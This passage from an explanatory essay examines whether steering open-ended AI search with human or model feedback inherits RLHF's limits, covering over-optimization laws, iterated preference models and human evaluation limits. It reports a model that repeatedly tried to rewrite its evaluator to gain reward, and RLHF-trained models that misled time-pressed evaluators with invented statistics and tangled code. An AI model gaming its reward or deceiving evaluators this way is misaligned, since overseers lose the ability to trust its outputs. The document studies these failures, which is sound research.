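where D is the distance between two artifacts and m is a margin. With a margin of 1 and distances of 2 and 2.5, the penalty is 0.5. It falls to zero once the third artifact is at least 1 further away than the second. The dimensions of this space then define the cells of the archive. As the search finds better artifacts, the program requests judgments on them too and retrains the model.

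No people took part in the two robot experiments. The program computed the answers to its own questions from the robots' true positions, so Ding and colleagues could compare the learned measure with the correct one. In a robotic arm task, the search reached a quality-diversity score of 72.5 with the learned measure, close to the 74.8 it reached with the correct one. A version that learned only from comparisons made at the start scored 54.5, which agrees with what Christiano and colleagues found about timing.

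These scores include every solution the search found, even ones it later discarded. On the final archive alone, the learned measure scored 56.4 in the arm task, against 74.8 for the correct measure. In a maze task the gap was wider, at 22.5 against 42.7, although the two measures scored almost the same when all solutions were included. The search with the learned measure was therefore good at finding varied solutions but worse at keeping them. This loss could build up in an open-ended search, because the archive supplies the parents of later artifacts.

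The method also worked on pictures from Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. DreamSim, a model trained on human judgments of similarity, was used both to answer the questions during the search and to measure the variety of the results, so that measurement is not independent. A blind study with 50 participants provides stronger evidence. Participants compared sets of pictures from simple prompts, and preferred the new method in 58 percent of answers and ordinary Stable Diffusion in 32 percent. For the ordinary sets, the program had generated the same number of images and kept those that best matched the prompt. In two-thirds of answers, participants rated the new method's pictures as more varied.

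*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that a similar method got better results than this on standard robot benchmarks. In that method, people judge which two of three items are most alike and which two differ most. In both methods, people's answers define only what counts as different. Ding and colleagues used another model, not people, to score how well each picture matched its prompt. Such methods could help a search produce a wider range of artifacts, but similarity judgments do not show which artifacts are desirable.

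### A language model as the judge

A language model is trained on a great deal of human opinion, so a researcher can use its judgments without first collecting human comparisons. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to evolve opinion pieces, stories and poems. In one test, a language model wrote stories about a spy and a politician by imitating examples from the archive. The program asked another model whether each was a high-quality story on that topic, and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the quality score. The second model's answers to similar questions, such as whether a story was a romance or a horror story, determined which cell of the archive the story belonged in.

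Over 2,000 rounds, this method achieved higher quality-diversity scores than four simpler ways of prompting a language model. Because a language model also produced those scores, Bradley and colleagues checked them against human ratings. Six annotators, all co-authors or their colleagues, rated texts without knowing which method had produced them. Two people rated each text, for a total of 280 ratings.

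The language model and a human annotator agreed on a text's category 73 percent of the time, the same rate as two human annotators. When both people chose the same category, the model agreed with them 82 percent of the time, and this rose to 95 percent when that category was not "neutral". The model was therefore about as reliable as another person for simple questions about the genre of a story or the mood of an opinion piece.

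Agreement on quality was weaker. Human ratings generally rose with the model's scores, but not among the texts with the highest scores, from 0.995 to 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search over-optimized, finding phrasings that the judging model overrated. Disagreement among the top scores is a problem because each cell of the archive keeps its highest-scoring text and so favours any text that the model overrates.

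The method's advantage also looks smaller in the human ratings. It scored 0.772 on a version of the quality-diversity score that used only human judgments. The best of the simpler methods, which gave a language model the same hand-written examples every time and did no search, scored 0.767. People rated the simpler method's texts slightly higher in average quality, at 4.1 out of 5 against 3.9. The annotators saw only five texts from each run, so these small differences may be due to chance, but they give little reason to think that human readers saw gains as large as those in the model's own scores.

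Bradley and colleagues also tried the approach on poems, using GPT-4 to write them, sort them by genre and tone, and rate them from 1 to 10. The evolved collection scored 130, while 200 separately generated poems scored 76. Because GPT-4 judged its own poems, these scores measure success by its standards.

### Choosing which tasks are interesting

A language model can also select what an agent learns next, which affects every skill the agent later builds on. An automatic search can favour tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, because these are currently neither too easy nor too hard. But a physical environment offers endless trivial variations that an agent can still learn, such as putting cutlery in slightly different places. Formulas for what makes a task interesting have tended to fail because searches find dull artifacts that satisfy them.

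In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) gave this judgment to a language model. They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, with 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks that repeated these with different quantities, and 1,023 that they treated as impossible for the agent. GPT-3 received a list of tasks the agent could already do well, with some worked examples, and predicted which other tasks people would find interesting. The program then multiplied the selection weight of every boring task by 0.001, so the agent practised an interesting task about 1,000 times as often as a boring one on which it was making equal progress.

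After 100 million time steps, the agent with the language model had learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks. An agent that chose tasks only by its learning progress had learned 9, and one that chose at random had learned 3. The agent with the language model had also learned more of the boring tasks than the others, even though it seldom practised them. Across all tasks, it had learned 82, compared with 55 for the learning-progress agent and 4 for the random one.

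To test GPT-3's choices, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with a selector they had built to represent perfect judgment. The agent did hardly any better, which shows that GPT-3 could recognise the kinds of boring task the researchers had made. In further tests, these included two tasks joined together and the same task in different words. The comparison does not measure how well GPT-3 agrees with people in general, because the researchers had decided for themselves what was interesting.

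A further experiment, in a simulated kitchen, used GPT-4 to invent the tasks. Given lists of what the agent could and could not yet do, GPT-4 proposed new tasks, such as slicing a potato, and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had succeeded. The agent learned 13 tasks this way, compared with only 2 when the program generated tasks at random and selected among them by learning progress. But the language model now decided both what was worth learning and what counted as having learned it, which had been human jobs.

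Zhang and colleagues expect any such model to show flaws once a search optimizes against it. They propose collecting more human ratings of the model's choices and retraining the model on them, as often as necessary. They call this open-endedness with human feedback, after RLHF, and leave it for future work. It would bring people back into the process, and the amount of work for them would depend on how often the model needs correcting.

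### Generating whole environments

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to generated environments, the third pillar of Clune's plan. POET could vary only a few numbers, but in OMNI-EPIC a language model writes a program for each new environment, including its objects, physics and reward. In principle, it can create any environment that a simulator can represent. The experiments used one physics simulator and a small wheeled robot with six possible actions.

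The system keeps an archive of tasks the robot has learned and tasks it has failed. In each round, a language model receives a group of similar tasks from the archive and describes a new one that should be interesting and possible to learn. A language model then turns the description into code, with up to five attempts to fix it if it doesn't run. A language model also compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new. The robot practises the tasks that pass, starting with the skills it learned on a related task.

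Code written by a language model then tests whether the robot has succeeded. If so, the task joins the archive. If not, the language model modifies the task, for example by changing the reward or simplifying the surroundings. After too many failures, the system stores the task as failed. In one run, the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, so the system combined the two into a harder bridge, which the robot also learned to cross. After the robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, later tasks with platforms did not involve pushing. This run produced 16 tasks that the robot completed, 6 that it failed and 1 that the system rejected as uninteresting.

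The system produced less varied tasks without the archive, or without the prompts and checks about interestingness. Faldor and colleagues also measured progress by counting the new tasks that the robot solved and a language model judged interesting compared with earlier ones. The count kept rising for as long as their budget let them run the system. But because a language model made that judgment too, the result does not show that people would have found the later tasks interesting.

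A study with 50 participants did compare the system with people on whether the robot had completed its task. Participants agreed with the automatic test only 72.7 percent of the time, although whether a robot has crossed a bridge should be much easier to judge than whether crossing it was worth learning. The test's mistakes can spread, because when the system wrongly marks a task as complete, it treats that task as a skill to build on.

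People wrote the prompts and the three task descriptions that started each run, but no one selected tasks while the system was running. The only human judgment in the selection was what the language models had learned from their training data. Some later systems leave this out too, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks parents without any model of what people find interesting.

### Whether any of this was a safety test

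None of the main experiments with these systems measured safety. Woolley and Stanley counted how many robots a search had to test, and the later papers measured the quality and variety of artifacts or how many tasks an agent learned. Both OMNI papers say that the benefits of more capable AI depend on solving its safety problems, but their experiments do not test whether a model of human interests makes an agent safer. An interesting task may also be dangerous. For example, a language model used to find new and worthwhile tasks could give a high rating to a new way of breaking into a computer.

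Ecoffet and colleagues had proposed tests that would come closer. In one, researchers would give a search one list of cells to fill with good artifacts and another of cells that represent dangerous artifacts. The search would pass if it filled the cells on the first list without finding a high-scoring artifact for any on the second. In a simpler test, novelty search would have to find as many new behaviours as possible without trying any that made the robot crash into a wall.

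Woolley and Stanley's mazes would suit the simpler test. Researchers could compare how many robots crash with and without a user selecting the parents, and then let a preference model trained on the user's choices select them instead. Users seem to have influenced where the robots went, since fewer ended up in the main dead ends when a person was selecting. But the users avoided dead ends because they wanted to reach the goal, and they might have chosen differently if the shortest route had involved hitting a wall.

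## Whether this steering is preference-based training

When a person picks the parents in a search, or a model picks them in the person's place, human judgments decide what the system produces next. RLHF does much the same to chatbots, and researchers have studied its failures for years. If steering an open-ended search is the same method under another name, those failures show where the safeguard is likely to break down. The argument that it is the same has four steps:

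1. When a person picks some candidates over others, the picks are comparison labels.
2. A model fitted to such picks is a preference model.
3. A search that favours what the model scores highly optimizes against the model.
4. Steering by selection therefore inherits the limits of preference-based training.

The proposal by Ecoffet and colleagues to test preference models in open-ended search comes close to this view.

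### Whether the steps hold

A user who selects 3 robots from a panel of 12 makes 27 comparisons, because each of the 3 is preferred to each of the other 9. RLHF could use these comparisons as training data. But the users in the maze experiments were choosing parents, so they could pick a robot that stopped far from the goal because it seemed likely to produce better descendants. A model fitted to their picks would predict a robot's promise, which is harder to check than its quality because it depends on descendants that don't exist yet.

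Comparisons also leave out how much better one option is than another. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which people always value option A at 1, but value option B at 10 in 40 percent of cases and at 0 in the rest, when they overlook its merits. B averages 4, but A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, so a model trained on them favours A. Many stepping stones in an open-ended search are like B, because their large value is easy to miss. Picks can serve as labels, but these labels may therefore favour safe and mediocre parents.

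A model fitted to a person's picks is more or less by definition a preference model. If the person selects by hand instead, the search has no model to exploit. Selection still favours whatever the person approves of, which may differ from what they want. For example, one simulated robot hand learned to move into the viewer's line of sight instead of grasping the object. Selection by hand therefore shares the limits of human judgment with preference-based training, but avoids the errors of an imperfect model of that judgment.

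Training directly on people's comparisons, without a separate preference model, has the same problem. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), models trained this way also get worse when optimized too far, and the decline follows the same kind of curve as in RLHF.

A search can optimize against a model even if nobody trains anything on the model's scores. In best-of-n sampling, a program generates n answers and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. MAP-Elites similarly keeps the highest-scoring candidate in each cell of its archive. Other searches optimize less strongly against a model, for example by using it to filter out dull tasks, and are less likely to exploit its mistakes, so the third step is a matter of degree.

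Sheth and colleagues argue that alignment is a distinct problem in open-ended AI, because such a system has no fixed objective and its values can emerge from the process itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a fixed reward gives at least some basis for predicting what the system will do. This is a good reason not to call the steering identical to preference-based training, but it doesn't make the safeguard stronger. Adding a preference model to an open-ended search introduces the weaknesses of preference models without removing the search's other pressures, such as competition between agents.

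### How over-optimization works

The most important of these limits is over-optimization, which means pushing a proxy score so far that the quality it stood for stops rising or falls. The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used models of the GPT-3 generation that are now very old. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a preference model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers, called it the "gold" model, and treated its scores as true quality. They had the gold model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller preference models on most of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

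They measured optimization by the distance d between the optimized system's answers and those of the original language model, where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over the optimized system's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9 and a d of 2.4.

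In best-of-n sampling, true quality followed the law

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where R is the average gold score and the original system scores zero. The coefficient α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β how quickly the gains wear away. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.1. At d = 2, true quality is 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. It peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and by d = 10 it is back to zero, so the system is no better than it was before the optimization. At d = 12 it is −2.4. The smaller preference model's own score tends to keep rising, and a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

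Gao and colleagues distinguish two main causes, one of which is noise in the preference model's scores. If noise and true quality vary equally and independently, an artifact that scores 4 points above average is really only about 2 points better. Under their assumptions, such noise makes the gains smaller but never turns them into losses.

The other cause is that optimization leads to outputs unlike any in the preference model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training comparisons, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues think this second cause is mostly responsible for the β term, and so for the fall. Larger preference models and more comparisons reduced the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, preference models of every size did little better than chance.

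Gao and colleagues chose the law's form using data up to n = 1,000, and it successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2. The coefficients in the example above only illustrate the shape, because reaching d = 5 by best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion answers. Reinforcement learning, whose law is R(d) = d(α − β ln d), moves much further from its starting point because each step builds on the one before. An open-ended search also builds each round on its earlier products, so it can move far even if each round considers few candidates.

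It is uncertain how well these laws would apply to an archive of programs or robots. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the preference model deliberately, and that the laws may not hold for systems that can.

Replacing the preference model with an automatic test may not help either. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a coding experiment in which running the program determined the reward, but the AI model could rewrite the evaluator. The model tried to do so from the start and failed, so it went back to solving the tasks. It returned to cheating once the shortcut yielded more reward than further improvement.

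### When the search is meant to leave its starting point

Developers using RLHF can stay near the start of the curve, before it falls, by stopping training early or by subtracting a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the original system. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not raise true quality at a given KL divergence, although this result may depend on the settings. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the penalty alone cannot fully prevent a system from exploiting its preference model.

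An open-ended search largely cannot use even this partial protection. Such a search must keep producing novelty, and a strong enough penalty on distance from the start would eventually prevent that. Many searches also begin with one agent or a few examples, so they have no fixed starting distribution from which to measure distance.

A search that generated 512 candidates, as POET did, and kept only the one with the highest preference score would move a distance of roughly 2.3 in one round. If these distances added up, the search would pass d = 10 in five rounds. A search that discarded only the lower-scoring half would move about 0.83 per round and take around twelve rounds. With the coefficients used above, both searches would then be no better than when they started, and further rounds would make them worse. Gentler selection delays the decline, but a search that never stops will still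 reach it if the preference model stays the same.

Testing the preference model in advance gives little protection. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, a model may predict people's choices well on the outputs it learned from and still fail on those that optimization leads to, some of which may be absent from the original data. A search that rewards novelty is designed to find such outputs.

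One experiment suggests that the starting point matters in archive-based search too. The story and opinion searches in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* normally began with hand-written examples, but in another version a language model wrote the initial texts. The judging model gave the two versions similar scores, but people rated the texts from the second at 2.2 out of 5 on average, against 3.9 with hand-written examples. The difference was smaller when the search changed its examples one at a time, which raised the average without hand-written examples to 2.8. The samples were small, but the human examples probably kept the search among texts that the judge could assess. A longer search would have more opportunity to move away from such texts.

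### Refreshing the preference model

As the outputs change, developers can keep collecting comparisons and retraining the preference model, which weakens the inherited limits. This is also common practice in RLHF, so it does not distinguish the two methods, though it is sometimes presented as an advantage of steering a search with continual feedback.

Gao and colleagues calculated how much refreshing might help with reinforcement learning. If k rounds of training cover equal parts of the distance d, with a new preference model for each, the law becomes

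R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

If α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 10, true quality is −1.5 without refreshing and 6.5 with five rounds. The formula depends on the length of each round, d/k, so doubling both the distance and the number of rounds doubles the quality. By this calculation, which is the best case for continual human feedback, a search could move away from its start forever and keep improving if somebody refreshed the model often enough.

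The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, that the distances can be added together, and that the judge's labels are as good in the thousandth round as in the first. Refreshing doesn't reduce the losses from noise, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) later tested refreshing directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a small language model over four rounds. After each round, a larger preference model standing in for people labelled pairs of the newest answers, and the researchers trained a new small preference model on those pairs. In the first round, true quality fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, a d of about 14. When every round restarted from the original language model, quality stayed positive at such distances by the fourth round.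 But the gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and some over-optimization remained with all of them.

Two details matter for open-ended search. The first is that keeping the comparisons from every round worked best, although training each new preference model then takes more compute as the rounds add up. The second is that restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable. When each round continued from the latest version instead, the language model over-optimized again in the second round, and its average true quality did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round partway back towards the earlier version worked better, but the worst runs still did not recover.

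An open-ended search resembles the version that failed to recover, because it builds on its own products and cannot start over each time without giving up its discoveries. The experiment was small and lasted only four rounds, but it suggests that new labels may come too late if the search has already built on an older preference model's errors.

Developers can also make better use of old labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the preference model as the system changes, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the system's current outputs. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. But the method requires the probability that the original system would have produced each labelled output, which many archive searches cannot supply. Reweighting also cannot help much with an artifact unlike anything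 in the old data.

People's preferences can change as well. *Controllable AI* describes work that lets preferences drift over time and finds that giving old comparisons less and less weight keeps the resulting errors bounded. Wolf and colleagues found that it is best to keep all the old data, but their stand-in judge had fixed preferences. In an open-ended search, what people find interesting must change, because they learn from the artifacts. A second bridge is less interesting than the first, even to someone whose tastes have stayed the same. Old labels may therefore be poor evidence of what people would now find interesting but still good evidence of what they consider harmful.

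### What a varied archive changes

RLHF normally trains one system, and its outputs tend to become less varied. Casper and colleagues explain how this can make errors persist. If the preference model overrates some feature, outputs with that feature become more common and appear more often in the next comparisons, while underrated alternatives disappear. People then have nothing better to choose, so new feedback can't easily correct the mistake.

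An archive reduces this problem because it preserves different kinds of artifact. If a line of descendants turns out badly, the search can go back to an older ancestor instead of restarting everything. An archive could also keep artifacts that appeal to different groups of people, whereas a single preference model tends to follow the majority.

The benefit depends on what the archive discards. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept agents with low scores, but in MAP-Elites an overrated artifact replaces a better one, and this can happen separately in every cell.

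Variety also doesn't stop a search from exploiting its judge. In another test, *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* replaced the judging language model with a model that measured how closely a text matched a short description. The highest-scoring texts closely resembled the description itself, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", and people rated them poorly.

The paper suggests using several judging models, which may have different blind spots. When Wolf and colleagues averaged the preference models from successive rounds, the average did not clearly beat the newest model alone, although combining worked better with larger models. Their models all learned from the same stand-in judge, so this was not a strong test of judges with independent errors.

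### Judging similarity or interest instead of quality

The argument that steering is preference-based training is weakest when people judge only how similar two artifacts are. These judgments produce a model of how artifacts differ, not of which ones people prefer, and both Ding and colleagues and *Diversity from Human Feedback* use such a model only to define variety.

The learned measure of difference is still a proxy that a search can exploit. An artifact that the measure places in an empty cell can enter the archive even if a person would see nothing new in it. In Ding and colleagues' robotic arm task, the search did better when the measure was better at predicting judgments it had not trained on, so low accuracy is a useful warning sign. Developers could check this accuracy during a run and collect more judgments when it drops. They would have to include recent artifacts in the check,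 since accuracy on old ones may not carry over.

Similarity judgments therefore avoid one of the inherited limits, but they lose most of the safety benefit. They can show that two computer viruses work differently, but not that the search should avoid both. The search can also still over-optimize whatever separate score measures quality.

Judgments of interest are closer to ordinary preferences. Someone who finds one task more interesting than another has compared them, and a model trained on such comparisons can overrate tasks, just as a model that scores helpfulness can overrate chatbot answers. Asking "Which is more interesting?" instead of "Which is better?" changes the errors the model makes but doesn't make it harder to exploit.

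### Which faults better practice can fix

An inherited limit is less serious if engineers know how to remove it. Casper and colleagues divide the faults of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which can be reduced but not fully overcome without a different method. They call the distinction soft and several cases marginal. The table shows how some of these faults would change in an open-ended search.

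| Fault in RLHF | Casper and colleagues' class | Likely effect of open-ended search |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators make careless mistakes | Tractable | Worse if people must judge a growing number of artifacts |
| Outputs become less varied | Tractable | Weaker, because the archive preserves variety |
| Outputs shift as the system and preference model train together | Tractable | Worse, because the shift has no planned end |
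| One preference model cannot represent a diverse society | Fundamental | Somewhat weaker if the archive keeps what different groups prefer |
| A preference model can generalize badly even from correct labels | Fundamental | Worse, because the search looks for unfamiliar artifacts |
| Optimizing an imperfect model leads to exploitation | Fundamental | Similar in each round, but the rounds continue |
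| People cannot judge very difficult work | Fundamental | Worse if artifacts keep becoming more complex |

The shift in outputs is an example of a tractable fault. Casper and colleagues note that developers usually deal with it by collecting new labels after a certain amount of training. Too many rounds of labelling waste people's time, while too few let the system move into areas where the preference model is unreliable. In an open-ended search the need for new labels never ends, so the fault is fixable only as long as people keep supplying them.

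Poor generalization is a fundamental problem because no finite set of examples can fully represent an unlimited range of outputs. In RLHF, developers can limit the damage by restricting what a system does and keeping it close to familiar outputs, but an open-ended search is valuable because it goes beyond them.

The most serious fault is that people cannot judge very difficult work, because the remedies for the other faults depend on correct labels. More comparisons, larger preference models and frequent refreshing all help a model copy human judgment more closely. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues, the stand-in judge was right by definition, however strange the answers became. A real person's judgments can be wrong, and a preference model that copied them perfectly would repeat the errors.

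## When people can no longer judge the output

Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness offers a possible reply to the worry that artifacts will become too difficult for people to judge. Under this definition, a system that people can no longer learn from is no longer open-ended for them, so people must be able to keep learning from any system that stays open-ended. How much safety this provides depends on whether they learn enough to keep judging its artifacts.

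### Learning more while falling further behind

The definition requires a longer history to improve the observer's predictions, but not by any minimum amount. The following formula is an invented illustration and does not come from Hughes and colleagues. Suppose that an observer who has seen t artifacts predicts artifact T, where t is less than T, with an average error of

ℓ(t, T) = 1 − (t + 1)/T²

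An error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and 1 means the worst. If the observer stops studying at any point, the error rises for later artifacts (as T grows), so the system is novel. For any particular artifact, the error falls as the observer studies longer (as t grows), so the system is learnable. Because both conditions hold forever, the system is open-ended for this observer.

An observer who has studied every earlier artifact has t = T − 1, so their error on the next one is 1 − 1/T. The table compares this with the error of an observer who has seen none.

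| Artifact | Error with no history | Error after studying all earlier artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 100th | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| 1,000th | 0.999999 | 0.999 |

An observer learns something from every artifact, and this always helps in predicting the next one, but by less and less. Studying nine artifacts reduces the error on the tenth by 0.09, while studying 99 reduces the error on the hundredth by only about 0.01, which leaves the observer hardly better at predicting it than a newcomer.

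Other systems that meet the definition are much easier to follow. If the error were 1 − (t + 1)/(2T), both conditions would still hold, but an observer who studied everything would always predict the next artifact with an error of 0.5. The definition counts both systems as open-ended, although people could keep up with only this one. Developers who wanted to rule out the harder system would need an additional requirement, such as a fixed limit on the error for the next artifact. Hughes and colleagues point out that researchers can measure how well people predict a system, so developers could test whether it stays within the limit and treat a steady rise in people's errors as an early warning.

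Real observers also forget, which the formula doesn't account for. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading ever more complex Wikipedia articles. Once the reader's memory is full, each new article pushes out an old one, and a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. From then on, seeing more of the system's history no longer helps, and the system stops being learnable. Societies partly get around this by compressing knowledge into forms people can remember and pass on, but that takes time, and an automated search can keep producing new output in the meantime.

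An observer who predicts every artifact perfectly may still not know which ones are dangerous. A chemist who has followed a search for new compounds might predict the exact structure of the next one without knowing whether it is poisonous. Conversely, a picture can surprise everyone and be obviously harmless. The error measure covers only the features the observer chose in advance, and the harm may come from one the observer left out.

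Sheth and colleagues therefore add a separate quantity, h(A), for the harm that an artifact A would do. The risk of a future artifact is the observer's expected value of h, given what the observer has learned so far. They make a similar addition for alignment with human values, noting that alignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. Somebody has to supply a measure of harm, and that person needs more than the ability to predict the system.

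Checking an artifact, understanding it, and judging its safety are separate abilities, and people can have any one of them without the others. Checking means finding out whether the artifact meets a stated standard, understanding means knowing why it works, and judging its safety means knowing what harm it could do.

### How RLHF made mistakes harder to catch

People can also lose the ability to judge without noticing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF made a language model's mistakes harder to catch. They used human judges, whereas Gao and colleagues had used a model, and chose tasks with known answers. The language models were small and are now old.

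In one task, the model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and generated an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators online, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Each task had 250 questions. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

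For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one preference model on human judgments of similar arguments and another on general comparisons of chatbot answers. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train one. In a pilot, the students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated the students by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

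| Measure | Reading, specific preference model | Reading, general preference model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in answers that people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of human verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |
| Share of wrong answers that people approved | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

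The models hardly improved at either task, so nearly all of the extra approval was a mistake. With the specific preference model, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after RLHF, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. Evaluators did not try less hard either, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them.

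The evaluators' comments suggest how the answers misled them. Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented statistics and quotations were more convincing. Its faulty programs became more tangled and had fewer helper functions, so evaluators could not follow the logic and relied on tests. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the problem's full test set, compared with 58.3 percent for the one written before.

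When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models got better at the tasks and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to have come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

The result from the reading task is more convincing because its general preference model came from the kind of data that developers use. In the programming task, the researchers chose a reward that imitated superficial checking, so it is less surprising that superficial checks failed.

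In both tasks, though, the evaluators were short of time. People without a time limit supplied the correct answers to the reading questions, so the questions were not too hard for people. The experiment shows that the evaluation limit depends on how much time people have, and that training a model for human approval can lower it. An open-ended search that produces thousands of artifacts a day would leave its human judges similarly short of time. It could also favour misleading artifacts just by keeping whatever people approved, even if no model was trained on human approval.

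### Proofs that people can check but not follow

More time would not help if the artifacts were too difficult for even the best experts to judge. Mathematics is the clearest current case, because AI now solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A Korean news article, *"AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고* (Hong, 2026), reports that OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, in 88 hours. Thousands of agents worked at once and exchanged 2.7 million messages. A person who spent a minute on each message would need 45,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work, to follow how they did it.

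People can find out whether a proof is correct without reading those messages. If a person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can check that every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier steps. The person who runs the program does not need to know why the proof works. The rules are the same however long the proof is and however intelligent its author.

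People still have to understand the statement that a proof establishes. A formal statement can look familiar but mean something else. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, because the natural numbers include no negative numbers. Reading a statement is usually far less work than reading its proof, but that may change in an open-ended search. A system could invent its own concepts and prove theorems about them, and people could be certain that the theorems were correct without knowing what they were about.

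Mathematicians disagree about how much it matters if they don't understand a correct proof. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The declaration appeared a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026).

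The declaration's signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem almost always involved a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until it could go into a textbook. AI companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly or isolated the new methods. The signatories warn that without mathematicians willing to do this work, ideas from AI would never become part of mathematics.

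This is a form of over-optimization. The number of solved problems was a good measure of understanding when people had to understand a problem to solve it. It became a worse measure once AI could produce the solutions directly, even if all the proofs are correct.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argues the other side. He says mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen sees a machine's formally verified proof as one more tool, and thinks mathematicians can decide for themselves which results are worth understanding. He compares such proofs to satellite navigation, which lets people find their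 position without any expertise.

The other respondent, M. Levent Doğan, agrees with the declaration that knowing a theorem is true differs from knowing why, but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded the number of results too.

Nguyen is right about correctness. A mathematician can build on a verified theorem as safely as on one from a textbook, and an open-ended search could do the same for millions of rounds without accumulating errors. The comparison with satellite navigation is weaker, because engineers understand how the satellites work and can repair them when they fail. There may be no one with that understanding of a proof that only a machine has worked through. That is tolerable for a theorem, which does nothing by itself, but much less tolerable for a machine or an AI system.

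Theoretical computer scientists are already dealing with papers whose authors may not understand them. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's main conferences, introduced experimental rules for 2027. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why people study them. Someone who writes a paper this way probably could not explain the result or say what should come next.

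The organisers also expected far more papers than the roughly 800 that each of the two previous conferences had received. They thought 1,200 to 1,600 likely, and STOC then listed 1,665 submissions. Even with only one reader per paper, each of the 99 programme committee members would have about 17 to read.

STOC allows authors to use AI, but every listed author must be human and nobody may submit more than five papers. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so a correct proof is no longer enough. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, which total roughly 700 hours. Authors may also use AI to prepare their slides, so a good talk is imperfect evidence of understanding.

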